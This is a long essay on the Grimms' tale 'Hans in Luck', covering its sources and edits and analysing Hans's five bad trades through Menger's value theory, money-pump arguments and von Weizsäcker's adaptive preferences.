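# Hans in Luck: the Grimm tale of bad trades, contentment and the money pump

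## The story and where it came from

"Hans in Luck" ("Hans im Glück" in German) is a comic tale about a servant who trades away seven years' wages on the walk home to his mother. He swaps a lump of gold for a horse and keeps trading until he owns nothing, and he is delighted nearly all the way. The tale is number 83 in Jacob and Wilhelm Grimm's *Kinder- und Hausmärchen* (Children's and Household Tales). The brothers added it in the second edition, in 1819, according to *Hans im Glück* in the USC Digital Folklore Archives.

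The German word *Glück* means both luck and happiness, so "Hans im Glück" can mean that Hans was lucky or that he was happy. Most arguments about the tale depend on the difference. The historian Ute Frevert, in *Hans in Luck or The Moral Economy of Happiness*, suspects that the English translator of 1823 chose "luck" on purpose because he did not believe Hans was happy. She may be right, but any English translator has to choose between the two meanings, so the title is weak evidence of what this one believed.

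### Five trades and a well

The Grimms' *Hans im Glück* begins with Hans, who has served his master for seven years, asking for his wages so he can go home. His master praises his faithful service and gives him a piece of gold as big as his head. Hans wraps it in a handkerchief, puts it on his shoulder and starts walking.

So far Hans's only trouble is the weight. When a rider trots past, Hans remarks out loud that riding is a fine thing, because you sit as if on a chair, never stub your foot on a stone, and save your shoes. The rider stops and asks why he is on foot. Hans explains that he has a lump to carry, and although it is gold, he can't hold his head straight for it and it hurts his shoulder. The rider offers to swap his horse for the gold. "With all my heart," Hans answers, in the Margaret Hunt translation that Standard Ebooks' *Hans in Luck* reproduces, and he warns the man that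 the lump will be hard to drag along. The rider helps him up, hands him the reins, and tells him to click his tongue and call "hopp hopp" when he wants to go faster.

Hans soon wants to go faster, so he clicks his tongue and calls out, and the horse throws him into a ditch. A farmer driving a cow along the road catches the horse. Hans, bruised and cross, swears that he will never mount it again, since a man could break his neck that way. He admires the cow, because its owner can stroll along behind it and be sure of milk, butter and cheese every day, and he says he would give a lot to have one. The farmer says that if it would please Hans so much, he will trade the cow for the horse. He then swings into the saddle and hurries off.

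The cow puts Hans in such a good mood that he stops at an inn, eats all the food he has with him, dinner and supper together, and spends his last few farthings on half a glass of beer. By noon he is crossing a hot heath, so thirsty that his tongue sticks to the roof of his mouth. He ties the cow to a withered tree and, having no pail, tries to milk her into his leather cap. He gets no milk, and he is so clumsy that the cow kicks him in the head, leaving him unsure for a while where he is. A butcher comes by with a young pig on a wheelbarrow, helps him up and gives him a drink from his flask. The butcher tells him that the cow is old and good for pulling or slaughter at best. Hans considers the meat, but he finds beef too dry. He thinks a young pig would taste quite different, and it could also be made into sausages. The butcher offers the pig for the cow "out of love for you", and Hans asks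 God to reward him.

Hans has no trouble with the pig. He is walking along, reflecting that every annoyance he meets is put right at once, when a lad joins him carrying a fat white goose. The lad explains that she has been fattened for eight weeks for a christening feast, and he lets Hans feel her weight. Hans replies that his pig is no bad one either, and for once he shows no wish to trade. Then the lad looks about uneasily, shakes his head and says that somebody has just stolen a pig from the mayor's sty in the last village. He fears that Hans has it on his rope. Men are out searching, he says, and if they catch Hans they will at the very least lock him up in a dark hole. Hans begs him to swap. The lad answers that he is running a risk but does not want to be to blame for Hans's misfortune, and he drives the pig quickly down a side path. Hans counts up his gains only after the swap: a good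 roast, goose fat for his bread for three months, and feathers for a pillow. He thinks his mother will be very pleased.

In the last village he meets a scissors-grinder singing at his wheel. The second line of the song, literally "and hang my little coat to the wind", is a German idiom for changing one's opinions to suit one's advantage, a joke lost in Hunt's English. Hans has no complaint about the goose, but he notices how cheerful the grinder is and supposes that he must be doing well. The grinder agrees and says that a proper grinder finds money every time he puts his hand in his pocket. He asks where the goose came from, and Hans recounts his trades in reverse, from the pig back to the seven years' service. The grinder congratulates him on having looked after himself so well each time, and says that all he needs now is to hear money jingle when he stands up. For that, he says, Hans must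 become a grinder too, which takes only a whetstone; the rest comes by itself. He has a slightly damaged one and wants only the goose for it. Hans hands her over. The grinder then picks up an ordinary heavy stone from the field and gives him that too, saying it will be useful for hammering old nails straight.

Hans walks on with shining eyes and decides that he must be a Sunday's child, for whom every wish comes true. But he has been on his feet since daybreak, he has eaten nothing since he celebrated getting the cow, and the stones weigh on him terribly. He can't help thinking how nice it would be not to carry them just now. He creeps to a well in a field and lays the stones on the rim, so as not to damage them when he sits down. As he bends to drink he nudges them, and both fall in. Hans jumps for joy. Then he kneels and, with tears in his eyes, thanks God for ridding him of the stones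 without giving him any reason to reproach himself. "There is no man under the sun so fortunate as I," he cries, and runs home to his mother. The brothers Grimm end the tale there, before she says anything.

Retellings change the details. In Edgar Taylor's early English version, as summarized in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Hans in Luck*, the wages are silver and the well is a pond. Frevert has the grindstone fall into a river. These changes matter little, but Taylor's Hans also ends up with only one stone, a common rough one off the ground, while the German Hans gets a poor but usable grindstone along with a worthless rock.

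### Wernicke's Hans and the Grimms' Hans

The Grimms did not collect this tale themselves. In *Household Tales*, they credit it to "Aug. Wernicke", who had published it in 1818 in number 33 of the journal *Wünschelruthe* ("divining rod") under the title "Hans Wohlgemut", roughly "Cheerful Hans". Little about Wernicke is certain, including his full name. Frevert calls him August Eduard and describes him as a young classicist, but elsewhere he appears as Friedrich August.

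Wernicke said that the tale came "from the mouth of the people", and the Grimms believed him and recorded it as oral tradition. Hamann (1906) also accepted his claim in *Die literarischen Vorlagen der Kinder- und Hausmärchen*, a study of the printed sources behind the collection. Frevert thinks Wernicke only pretended that the tale was oral. She cites the folklorist Hans-Jörg Uther, who has made the main case against an oral origin. Uther regards "Hans Wohlgemut" as a literary fairy tale, a story that an educated author composed in the folk manner, and argues that its fixed chain of trades kept it from circulating as a true oral tale.

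Uther is probably right about the text. The only positive evidence for an oral source is Wernicke's own statement, and German writers of the period had good reason to claim one, since folk poetry was in fashion. Hamann also noticed details in Wernicke's version that don't fit well with his own view of it: joke place names (Gernefrass, something like "Gladly-Guzzle", and Susewedel) and pious oaths, which he took as signs of a Catholic author. None of this is decisive, since village storytellers also swear and make jokes. A literary text can also contain an old joke. The tale reminded Grimm and Grimm of a comic piece about a man named Block, who buys seven yards of cloth for a coat. The coat shrinks to a doublet, then to trousers, stockings, gloves and a thumb-stall, and finally to a girdle, and Block does not get even that. Wernicke could easily have heard a similar joke and written it up.

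What the Grimms did to his text is clearer. Hamann lists the changes, most of them small. They cut the place names and the oaths. They made more of the milking scene, adding the withered tree, the leather cap and the daze after the kick. They slipped in homely phrases, such as Hans "gathering up his limbs" after his fall. For the grinder's original rhyme, about polishing everything until it sparkles like a carbuncle, they substituted the proverb that a trade has a golden floor, meaning that a craftsman always has a living. (The familiar text has that proverb and a new rhyme as well.)

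The change of tone matters more, because it left much more room for argument about the story. According to Frevert, Wernicke framed it as a moral lesson in which Hans ends up poor because he does not calculate. Wilhelm Grimm did not fully adopt that framing, and made Hans an amiable, slightly naive man who harms nobody and follows his own wishes. The narrator never calls Hans a fool. He calls him "the good Hans", reports what everybody says, and leaves the reader to notice how fast the farmer rides away. This kinder version became one of the dozen or so favourites in the collection, and its illustrators, starting with George Cruikshank in 1823, have usually drawn a man enjoying himself.

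### A fairy tale run backwards

"Hans in Luck" is type 1415 in the Aarne–Thompson–Uther (ATU) index, which folklorists use to classify traditional plots by number. *Trading Away One's Fortune* (Ashliman, 1999) includes it with three other tales of the same type, from England, Norway and Denmark, whose heroes make equally bad trades but get very different receptions when they come home. The Grimms also knew of a German-language version in which the bargain turns out to Hans's advantage.

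The story reverses the usual fairy tale, in which a poor boy leaves home, passes some tests and ends up with gold, a kingdom or a princess. Hans has his gold in the first paragraph and spends the rest of the story giving it up. He meets no magic and comes home to his mother without a bride. The folklorist Lutz Röhrich, whom Wang quotes in *Hans im Dao*, calls him an anti-hero who loses his hard-earned property piece by piece through incredibly foolish-looking decisions, until he is literally empty-handed.

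Fools are common in the collection, but they tend to win. The simpleton of "The Golden Goose", number 64, marries a king's daughter. In 1819, the year Hans joined the collection, Wilhelm Grimm wrote, in a passage Wang also quotes, that the simpleton humbles worldly cleverness because he is pure of heart, and that he alone wins *Glück*. Hans fits this theory if *Glück* means happiness, but not if it means fortune, which all goes to the worldly clever people he meets.

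### Market value, subjective value and preference

Frevert describes the difference between Hans and his critics in economic terms. She writes that Hans chooses goods for a subjective utility that he works out on the spot, not for their exchange value. She doesn't go through the trades one at a time, but the first one illustrates this difference, and describing that trade properly takes three terms.

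The *market value* of a thing is what other people would give in exchange for it. By this measure, Hans's swap of his gold for the rider's horse is absurd, because a lump as big as a man's head would buy a whole stable of horses. Hans knows the lump is gold and tells the rider so.

*Subjective value* is how much a thing matters to a particular person, given that person's wants and situation. Hans wants to get home, he is on foot, and his shoulder hurts from carrying the gold. A solid lump as big as his head would weigh about eighty kilograms, more than most people could carry down the road, let alone in a handkerchief. To him, at that moment, the gold is mainly a load and the horse is something to ride. The rider is in a different situation, so he values them differently.

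A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another. Hans prefers the horse to the gold and the rider prefers the gold to the horse, so each gets what he wants more. Both can be pleased with the exchange, even though the rider leaves with nearly all the market value.

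## What Hans gains and loses in each trade

Hans and the rider each leave their swap with something they like better than what they had. In *Principles of Economics* (1871), the Austrian economist Carl Menger built a general theory of why people trade from cases like this. Adam Smith had pointed to a propensity to barter, but Menger did not believe that people trade for the fun of it. Two farmers with plenty of the same barley could pass bushels back and forth all day, he wrote, but other people would think they were insane.

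Menger argues that people trade because it lets them meet their needs better. Suppose one farmer has grain rotting in his field and no wine, while his neighbour is about to pour away old wine and doesn't have enough to eat. If they swap, both are better off, though nobody has produced anything new. They can gain even when neither has anything to waste and the goods differ in market value, as long as each values what he gets above what he gives up, both recognise this, and they can carry out the exchange.

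In Menger's longest example, two frontiersmen trade horses for cows. They live alone in a forest and have the same needs. Each man needs his first horse to grow enough food to live, so Menger gives it a value of 50. A second horse is worth 40, a third 30, a fourth 20, a fifth 10 and a sixth nothing, and cows have the same values. One man has six horses and one cow, and the other has one horse and six cows. In the first swap, each gives up an animal worth 0 to him and gets one worth 40. The second swap gains each of them 20, the third changes nothing, and a fourth would lose each of them 20, so they stop at two or three. Menger explains in a footnote that the numbers show only relative importance, so a satisfaction of 40 matters twice as much as one of 20.

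The same horse can therefore be worth 50 or nothing to the same man, depending on what else he has. The frontiersmen benefit from this because they trade their spare animals first. Hans has no spares and hands over nearly everything he owns in each trade, so a mistake leaves him much worse off.

Frevert's claim about subjective utility fits Menger's first condition well. She adds that Hans chooses "without long-term reflection and calculation", although his choices also serve a lasting aim, getting home to his mother as fast as he can. She is less convincing when she traces his happiness to the pleasure of concrete consumption, because he consumes almost nothing that he trades for. He gets one short ride, which ends in a ditch, and he never tastes the milk, the pork or the goose. He mostly enjoys the prospect of these things, so it makes sense to judge each trade both by what he expects when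 he agrees to it and by what the thing would actually do for him.

Menger moved towards a distinction of this kind late in life. Ludwig von Mises, a later economist of the same school, quotes the passage in *Epistemological Problems of Economics*. In it, Menger separates real wants from imaginary ones, which come from "defective knowledge" of one's own needs, and remarks that people act on their "momentary opinions" about what they need. Mises thought the edition containing this passage was no improvement on the first. Hans is mostly mistaken about animals and stones rather than his own nature, but he too acts on wrong opinions.

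The economists Peter Oberender and Thomas Rudolf (2004) also devoted an article to the tale in *Wirtschaftswissenschaftliches Studium*, a German economics journal. They analysed it using microeconomic utility theory, which explains choices by how people rank their options. Examining the five trades one by one, which Frevert doesn't do, reveals four different causes of a bad bargain.

### Eighty kilograms of gold

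What Hans gains from the first trade depends on how heavy the gold is. The figure of eighty kilograms comes from multiplying the volume of an adult's head, a little over four litres, by the density of gold, 19.3 kilograms per litre. But "as big as his head" may be a storyteller's exaggeration. A lump half as wide in every direction would have an eighth of the volume and weigh about ten kilograms, which Hans could carry, though it would tire him after a few miles.

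If the gold is anywhere near the full weight, Hans's complaint about carrying it is an understatement, and gold he can't get home is worth much less to him than its price. He is also right to warn the rider, who has just given away the horse that could have carried the gold and now has to carry it on foot.

The trouble with trading the gold for the horse is the terms. When two people barter, their preferences limit the terms but don't settle them. Moss (1978), in *Carl Menger's Theory of Exchange*, credits the economist F. Y. Edgeworth with proving in 1881 that a range of final bargains is possible. Gold is soft enough to cut, and the rider would surely have sold his horse for a corner of the lump. Hans could then have loaded the rest on the horse and led it home. Instead he took the first offer, which was for the whole lump. In Ludwig Bechstein's version of the story, on the website World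 of Tales, the rider hurries out of sight because he thinks the lad may come to regret the deal.

The first cause of a bad bargain is accepting poor terms to end a real discomfort. Hans knows what he is giving away, but his shoulder hurts and he wants it to stop. Menger thought that people usually care most about the satisfactions that keep them alive, and rank the others by how long and how intense they are. By that standard, Hans should value years of food and comfort for himself and his mother far more than relief from a sore shoulder, but he is thinking only about the pain he feels now.

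### A dry cow, a better sausage and two lies

Hans has a good reason to get rid of the horse, which he can't ride and which might kill him. His mistake is about the cow, and it comes from missing information, the second cause. He wants her for her milk, and the farmer, who may well know she won't give any, tells him nothing about her. The farmer doesn't lie, and Hans doesn't ask how old the cow is or try to milk her before he agrees.

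It isn't certain that the cow is dry. The evidence is that Hans, a clumsy beginner, got no milk from her, and that the butcher, who was about to acquire her, called her old. The butcher is probably telling the truth, but he stands to gain if Hans thinks the cow is worth little.

Hans then trades the cow for the pig, partly because he finds beef too dry and likes sausages. Taste is the third cause, and it makes a bargain bad only to other people. This is the easiest of the five swaps to defend, because if Hans likes pork better, a pig worth half as much as the cow at market can still be worth more to him. Menger writes that value is "nothing inherent in goods", in a passage that the economics website Econlib reproduces in *Carl Menger on Value*.

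The fourth cause is deception, which accounts for the last two trades. The Grimms never say that the lad with the goose is lying about the stolen pig, but a boy who believed people were searching for it would hardly be so keen to take it. The lie changes what Hans thinks he already has. If he believes it, swapping the pig for a goose is prudent, because a pig that gets its owner locked up is worse than no pig at all.

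The grinder's promise changes what Hans thinks he is getting. The grinder tells him that he needs only a grindstone to be a grinder, though the man is standing beside his own cart and wheel. Hans has neither, and nobody has taught him to sharpen anything.

Both lies interfere with Menger's second condition, that the two people recognise a real gain, because they make Hans see a gain that isn't there. Menger remarks that people who have made a losing exchange could do nothing better than revoke it. This may be why the farmer and the lad hurry away, but Hans never asks for anything back.

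### The trades in figures

The table illustrates these trades with invented figures. Market value is in coins, and value to Hans is in points that, like Menger's, show only relative importance. In each cell, the first number is for what Hans gives and the second is for what he gets.

| Trade | Market value | Value to Hans as he expects it | Value to Hans once he knows the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
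| Gold for horse | 10,000 → 100 | 20 → 50 | 500 → 10 |
| Horse for cow | 100 → 40 | 10 → 60 | 10 → 15 |
| Cow for pig | 40 → 20 | 15 → 40 | 15 → 40 |
| Pig for goose | 20 → 5 | −50 → 25 | 40 → 25 |
| Goose for stones | 5 → 1 | 25 → 100 | 25 → −10 |

Hans expects to gain from every trade but loses market value each time. Judged by what he wants and the actual facts, he loses on three of the trades and gains on two, the horse for the cow and the cow for the pig. He can't ride, so even an old cow is some use to him, and the pig is what he likes to eat.

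Those two trades are gains only because the last column counts what Hans would get from each animal by keeping and using it, which is all he ever plans to do with one. Gold is the exception, since he can only spend it. If he had thought of selling the animals, both trades would be losses too, because the price of a horse would buy a cow with money left over.

Hans's expected gains in the middle column add up to 255 points, yet he starts with gold he values at 20 and finishes with stones he values at −10. This is because he loses 285 points through disappointment after the trades. The value he places on the horse falls from 50 to 10 when it throws him, on the cow from 60 to 15 when she gives no milk, on the pig from 40 to −50 when the lad frightens him, and on the stones from 100 to −10 as he carries them. Hans doesn't count these losses. He compares each new thing with his lowered opinion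 of the old one, so every trade looks like an improvement.

The last trade is the clearest case of a voluntary, welcome exchange that leaves a person worse off, judged by his own wants. Hans takes the stones freely and is overjoyed to have them. But he takes them because he wants to find money whenever he puts his hand in his pocket, and they will not give him that. We can see this without knowing any prices or deciding what he ought to want. He also gives up a goose he could have eaten, and soon afterwards he is tormented by hunger.

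The trade with the lad fails in the same way. Hans wanted to stay out of jail and eat pork, and if the lad was lying, Hans could have done both.

### A dollar for a quarter

The gold is a harder case because nobody lied to Hans about it. The 500 points in the table are a guess at how much it would have been worth to him, and a defender of Hans can fairly ask what that guess is based on.

In a 2010 essay for Econlib, Max Borders tells a story that supports the defence of Hans's trades, although he doesn't mention Hans. He was drying his laundry before a dinner and was one quarter short. A man came in with a bag of quarters, and Borders gave him a dollar for one. He paid four times the market value but had dry trousers for the dinner, and he asks by whose standards he could have chosen better. Hans could ask the same question, because town prices don't determine what a huge lump of gold was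 worth to him on that road, with his shoulder hurting and a horse in front of him.

Borders also objects to correcting people's choices by what they would have chosen with better information. He argues that nobody can know this about someone else. If he is right, the whole last column should be removed. But we don't need to guess about the cow, because Hans finds out that he can get no milk from her and changes his mind at once. The objection is much stronger against the figure for the gold, because Hans never says he misses it.

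But Hans handed over all seven years' wages at once, while Borders kept the rest of his money after the trade in the laundry room. Hans could also have got a better rate from the man he was talking to by offering him only a piece of the gold, whereas Borders had little time to look for one.

Hans's own later wishes also count against the trade. Moss explains that, for Menger, the market value of what people own is a rough guide to how well they can provide for their needs, whatever they turn out to be. Later that day Hans wants a cow, sausages, goose fat, a feather pillow and money in his pocket. The gold's price mattered to him because it would have paid for all of these many times over.

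*The Exchange Value of a Magic Bean* (2014), an essay from the Foundation for Economic Education, quotes the sociologist Georg Simmel on cases where we want exactly this thing and nothing else, even if another would please us as much or more. The essay compares this to barter in fairy tales, such as one in which a young man wins the help of rats with a cargo of cheese rinds. Hans doesn't want any of his purchases in this way, since he gives each up within hours. The only thing he wants in this way is to be at home with his mother. The gold was a nuisance for that purpose, and he was right to want the horse, but he paid far more for it than he had to.

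## Whether Hans is a money pump

Hans agrees gladly to every trade and ends up with nothing. Philosophers have long argued about whether a series of trades like this can show that a person's preferences are irrational. Their main example is the *money pump*, in which a person accepts each trade as an improvement but ends up back where they started with less money. The comparison with Hans is this report's own, as no published reading of the tale as a money pump has turned up.

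### The dean's three contracts

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a dean in 1955 with three contracts on his desk. A candidate comes in to accept a full professorship at $5,000. The dean has heard that she would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays much more, and he hints for a bribe until she gives him $20 for the swap. He then mentions an associate professorship at $5,500, and she pays another $20 for it because it has more prestige for only slightly less money. For the same reason, she pays a third $20 to get back the full professorship. She now has the contract she came in to accept but is $60 poorer, and the dean is suggesting the assistant professorship again.

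The candidate has *cyclic preferences*. She prefers full professor to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. She chooses by prestige when the salaries differ by $500 and by money when they differ by $1,000, and each comparison looks sensible by itself.

The fee matters because it turns a circle of trades into a loss. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get the thing she prefers. If so, a person with cyclic preferences will in some situation pay for a thing she could have kept for free. He concludes that the preferences themselves are irrational, even if each payment makes sense to someone who has them.

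### A farthing a trade

A swindler could pump Hans using only the gold, the horse and the cow. Suppose Hans prefers the horse to the gold, the cow to the horse and (this part is invented) the gold to the cow, and will pay a farthing for each improvement. He pays one farthing to swap the gold for the horse, another to swap the horse for the cow, and a third to get the gold back. He is now three farthings poorer with nothing gained, and the swindler can start over. In the tale this could not go on for long, because Hans spends his last farthings on beer soon after he gets the cow.

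A circle through all of Hans's goods would take six trades, and the Grimms describe five of them. Nobody offers him the sixth, which would exchange the stones for the gold. The rider has left with the gold, and the other four traders never had it. The traders don't need a money pump to profit from Hans, because they keep the goods he gives them, whereas a swindler running a pump returns the goods and profits from the fees.

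A chain of choices that never returns to an earlier good can't show that someone's preferences are cyclic. Hans trades his gold for a horse, the horse for a cow, the cow for a pig, the pig for a goose and the goose for stones, and he is overjoyed when the stones fall into the well. These choices fit a consistent ranking in which each outcome is better than the one before, from gold at the bottom to empty hands at the top. The ranking is strange, but a man who held it couldn't be used as a money pump, because he would never pay to swap what he had for something he ranked lower.

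This ranking doesn't explain why Hans never simply abandons what he is carrying. If he liked empty hands best, he could have left the gold at his master's door. He even lays the stones carefully on the rim of the well so as not to damage them. Perhaps he prefers losing them by accident to keeping them, and keeping them to throwing them away. That would fit with his thanking God for sparing him any reason to reproach himself.

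This repairs the ranking by splitting one outcome, having no stones, into two. Gustafsson warns that if we could split outcomes without limit, any series of choices would count as rational. He would treat two outcomes as different only if a rational person could care about the difference. Hans's case meets this test, since a sensible person might well mind throwing away his own property. But the ranking now fits Hans's choices partly because we adjusted it after seeing them.

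The best evidence that Hans is inconsistent is his reason for taking the grindstone. He wants it because it will keep money in his pocket, yet he had a fortune in gold that morning and has just told the grinder about it. If the grinder had offered him the lump of gold for the goose and a farthing, Hans might have said yes, and after five trades he would have had what he started with, less a farthing.

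He might also have said no, because coins that turn up in his pocket are less trouble than a lump of gold that hurts his shoulder. Even if he had agreed, a second round of trades would probably have failed. Gustafsson holds preferences constant throughout his examples, but Hans's have changed. With the gold back on his shoulder he would want something to ride, but he has sworn never again to mount the horse that threw him into a ditch, and he has learned that the cow gives no milk.

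The grindstone is better evidence of a mistake about means. In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn distinguishes wanting a thing for its own sake from wanting it for what we believe it will bring. New information can change what we want as a means while our aims stay the same. Hans wants the stone because he believes the grinder's promise, and he doesn't notice that the gold would have served the same aim far better. This mistake is foolish, but it doesn't make his preferences circular.

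### Seeing the pump coming

Some philosophers think that even a person with truly cyclic preferences can escape the pump by looking ahead. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, explains how. Suppose the Hans with cyclic preferences knows that the swindler will offer him the horse, then the cow, then the gold, and that the offers stop as soon as he refuses one. He can reason backwards from the last offer:

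1. If he has the cow, he will pay the third farthing for the gold.
2. So taking the cow means ending up with the gold and three farthings poorer. He would rather keep the horse and be one farthing poorer, so he will refuse the cow.
3. The first offer is therefore a simple choice between the gold and the horse. He takes the horse and stops there.

He has paid one farthing for something he prefers, and nobody has pumped him.

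Rabinowicz used to accept this reply, but in 1997 he found a pump that works on people who look ahead. There are still three rounds, but the swindler is persistent, so if Hans refuses an offer, he gets the same offer again in the next round. In the last round he will accept whatever swap he is offered, since nothing comes after it. He knows this in the second round, so he sees that accepting will take him one step further round the circle than refusing. He prefers each further step even after paying for it, so he accepts then too. The same reasoning applies in the first round, where refusing would leave him with the cow and two farthings poorer, and accepting will leave him with the gold and three farthings poorer, which he prefers. He therefore accepts all three offers, knowing what will happen, although he could have kept the gold without paying anything by refusing them all.

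This reasoning requires Hans to assume that he would still choose rationally after making an irrational choice, and he might doubt that. Gustafsson avoids this problem by having the swindler ask for money first. In Hans's case, the swindler offers to go away for a farthing. If Hans refuses, the swindler offers him the cow for the gold, and if he refuses that, the horse for the gold. Accepting any of the three offers ends the dealing. Hans would accept the horse, because he prefers it to the gold. Expecting this, he would accept the cow when it was offered, because he prefers it to the horse. Expecting that, he pays the farthing at the start, because he prefers the gold minus a farthing to the cow.

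Foresight is therefore a poor defence for anyone whose preferences really are circular. But Rabinowicz doubts that this makes such preferences irrational. He thinks a person can have good grounds for preferences that others can exploit, for instance when the options differ in several ways that all matter.

The tale can't settle this dispute, because Hans doesn't look ahead. He treats each offer as if it were the only one he will ever get, which Gustafsson calls choosing myopically. Gustafsson also requires the victim to know the whole scheme in advance, since losing to someone who knows more need not be irrational. Hans lacks that knowledge, and the last two people he trades with lie to him. Gustafsson adds that freely losing money isn't irrational if you don't prefer to have more of it. That might excuse Hans when he gives up the gold, but by the time he meets the grinder he wants money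 very much.

### Preferences that change on the road

These pumps all assume that a person's preferences stay the same. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker studied preferences that change with what a person has. Economists usually judge whether people are better off by those people's own preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he compares doing this when preferences change to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table.

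Von Weizsäcker starts with the *improvement sequence*, a series of changes in which a person moves each time to something he prefers at that moment. Hans's five trades form such a sequence. An improvement sequence could in principle end where it began, and von Weizsäcker asks when it can't. His answer depends on *adaptive preferences*, which shift in favour of what a person already has or is used to. More exactly, if someone who is used to *x* prefers *y*, he must still prefer *y* to *x* once he is used to *y*. With adaptive preferences, a man in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after he moves there.

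Von Weizsäcker proved that, under certain conditions, a person with adaptive preferences can't go round in a circle of improvements. The full proof is long, but he also gives a short one for the case where we can put numbers on satisfaction. Write U(*b*; *a*) for how good *b* is to a person who is used to *a*, and suppose that everything is at its best for someone who is used to it. If he moves from *a* to *b* and then to *c*, each time because he prefers to, then

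U(*a*; *a*) < U(*b*; *a*) ≤ U(*b*; *b*) < U(*c*; *b*) ≤ U(*c*; *c*).

At each "<" the person makes a change he wants. At each "≤" he gets used to the result, which never makes it worse for him. The numbers keep rising, so he can't get back to *a*. The proof doesn't apply to Hans because he is usually disappointed after a swap, so his numbers fall at the "≤" steps, where the proof needs them to rise or stay level.

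The general theorem has three conditions. *Continuity* means that a very small change in the goods or in the person's tastes doesn't reverse a clear preference. *Non-satiation* means that more of every good is always better. *Regularity* is a technical condition on the curve through all the combinations that a person likes exactly as much as a given one. For any two different tastes, these curves must either be identical or meet only at the given combination. With more than two goods, von Weizsäcker needs a further assumption about how adaptation works across them.

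Without these conditions, von Weizsäcker shows that adaptive preferences can still lead in a circle. Here is his example, with three of Hans's animals in place of his A, B and C:

| What the person is used to | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | Cow | Horse | Pig |
| Cow | Pig | Cow | Horse |
| Pig | Horse | Pig | Cow |

Each row is a consistent ranking, and after every swap the person still prefers the new animal to the one he gave up. But he goes from the horse to the cow, then to the pig and back to the horse. Hans's situation is closer to this example than to the theorem, because he chooses between a few whole animals and can't adjust the amounts. When he jumps for joy at losing his stones, he also seems to break the rule that more is always better.

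His preferences don't look adaptive either. In the lecture *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, von Weizsäcker (2012) describes a well-known experiment in which half the students in a class get a coffee mug. On average, the owners ask substantially more for a mug than the others will pay. Hans tends instead to lose interest in things once they are his. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) calls preferences like this "anti-adaptive" and says it may be possible to lead such a person in a circle through a series of apparent improvements that bring no real improvement.

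In the lecture's example, a man with anti-adaptive preferences gladly sells his piano for €500, but once it is gone he values a piano at €700, so he buys it back at that price. He has the piano again but is €200 poorer. This makes him a money pump, although his preferences are not circular at any single moment. Von Weizsäcker expects such preferences to be rare, because people would learn from their losses and because, over human history, swindlers would have made life hard for anyone who had them.

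Hans resembles the piano owner, and the theorem can't rule out his trading in a circle. But he isn't clearly anti-adaptive. He gives up the horse and the cow only after trying to use them, so he may have learned something about them rather than simply grown tired of them. He is content with the pig and the goose. Most importantly, he never wants back anything he has traded away.

If Hans did have adaptive preferences and met all the conditions, the theory would count the stones as better than the gold, because a chain of willing trades leads from the gold to the stones. Von Weizsäcker treats the end of an improvement sequence as better, in a sense, than its beginning, even for a person who would refuse to trade the first directly for the last. He supports this with an axiom that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, provided they don't expect to go round in a circle.

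In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty* (2014), the economist Christoph Vanberg criticises this part of the theory. He points out that the person at the beginning may not agree that the end is better, so the judgement is the economist's. The axiom is plausible for someone who gradually learns to enjoy playing the piano, but people also get used to alcohol and tobacco one step at a time. He also worries that the theory could justify forcing people to go straight to the end for their own good. For Hans, that would mean taking the gold from him at his master's door and handing him two stones. Vanberg adds that if the aim is to let people choose for themselves, we don't need a single correct ranking of the outcomes.

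Vanberg's objection is good. Von Weizsäcker could fairly reply that his theory is about changing tastes, and that Hans took the stones because of a lie. But this reply doesn't answer the objection in the case of tobacco, which people can come to want while knowing what it does.

### Which Hans should judge

Vanberg's objection raises the question of which of a person's preferences should count when they change over time. *Value drift* is a gradual change in what someone values, which their earlier self might not have approved of. If Hans's values drifted, there are at least three ways to judge his day.

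Hans does badly by the preferences he starts with. He asks his master for his wages so he can take them home, but he gets home without them. If his master had offered him a worn grindstone and a rock for seven years' work, Hans would probably have complained.

Hans does well in each trade by the preferences he holds at the time. But von Weizsäcker argues that we can't compare amounts of satisfaction measured by different preferences, so this doesn't mean that Hans does well overall. Rabinowicz gives an example of good choices that add up to a loss. A husband and wife share their property. The wife prefers *y* to *x* and *x* to *z*, while the husband prefers *z* to *y*. A trader lets the wife swap *x* for *y*, then the husband *y* for *z*, then the wife *z* for *x*, and can charge a small fee each time. Neither has cyclic preferences and each acts rationally, but together they lose money.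 Rabinowicz thinks that one person at different times is in much the same position. Hans when he wants a horse and Hans when he wants to be a grinder are like a couple who share their property but don't coordinate their trades.

Judged by his final preferences, Hans does best of all, because at the well he thinks himself the luckiest man alive. Leaving aside whether such contentment is good for him, this is weak support for the trades, because any loss would pass the same test if the loser came to like it.

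There is no agreed rule for choosing between these verdicts. Spohn discusses Ulysses, who knows that the Sirens' song will change what he wants and takes precautions so that he can't act on his new desires. His earlier preferences should clearly take priority in that case. But Spohn argues that the usual models of such decisions leave out information needed to tell when a person should bind his later self and when he should let that self decide.

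The first verdict is the most convincing for Hans, because his later choices depend so heavily on missing facts and lies. If the Hans who takes the stones knew what they were worth, he would presumably side with the Hans who asked for his wages. This also suggests that his values drifted very little. All day he wants to get home, eat well and avoid discomfort. He is glad to be rid of a heavy lump in the morning and just as glad to be rid of two heavy stones at the well. The main change in between is in his beliefs about horses, cows and grindstones.

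## Whether Hans is right to be happy

At the well, Hans cries that nobody under the sun is as *glücklich* as he is. The word can mean "happy" or "lucky", and he might be right about his happiness but wrong about his luck. Ludwig (2002) illustrates the two senses of *Glück* with finding a coin in the street, which is chance, and with the happiness of two people in love, which comes from deep feelings.

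German used to have a separate word for the second sense. According to Frevert, eighteenth-century speakers used *Glück* for events that nobody could predict or control, and *Glückseligkeit* for lasting joy. *Glückseligkeit* fell out of use in the nineteenth century, and *Glück* took on both meanings. In English, Hunt's Hans calls himself only "fortunate", but in the 1823 translation he cries "How happy am I!" and adds that no mortal was ever so lucky. This counts against Frevert's suspicion about the translator. Even so, the title "Hans in Luck" sounds like a joke about a man who has lost everything, while "Hans im Glück" can simply describe how he feels.

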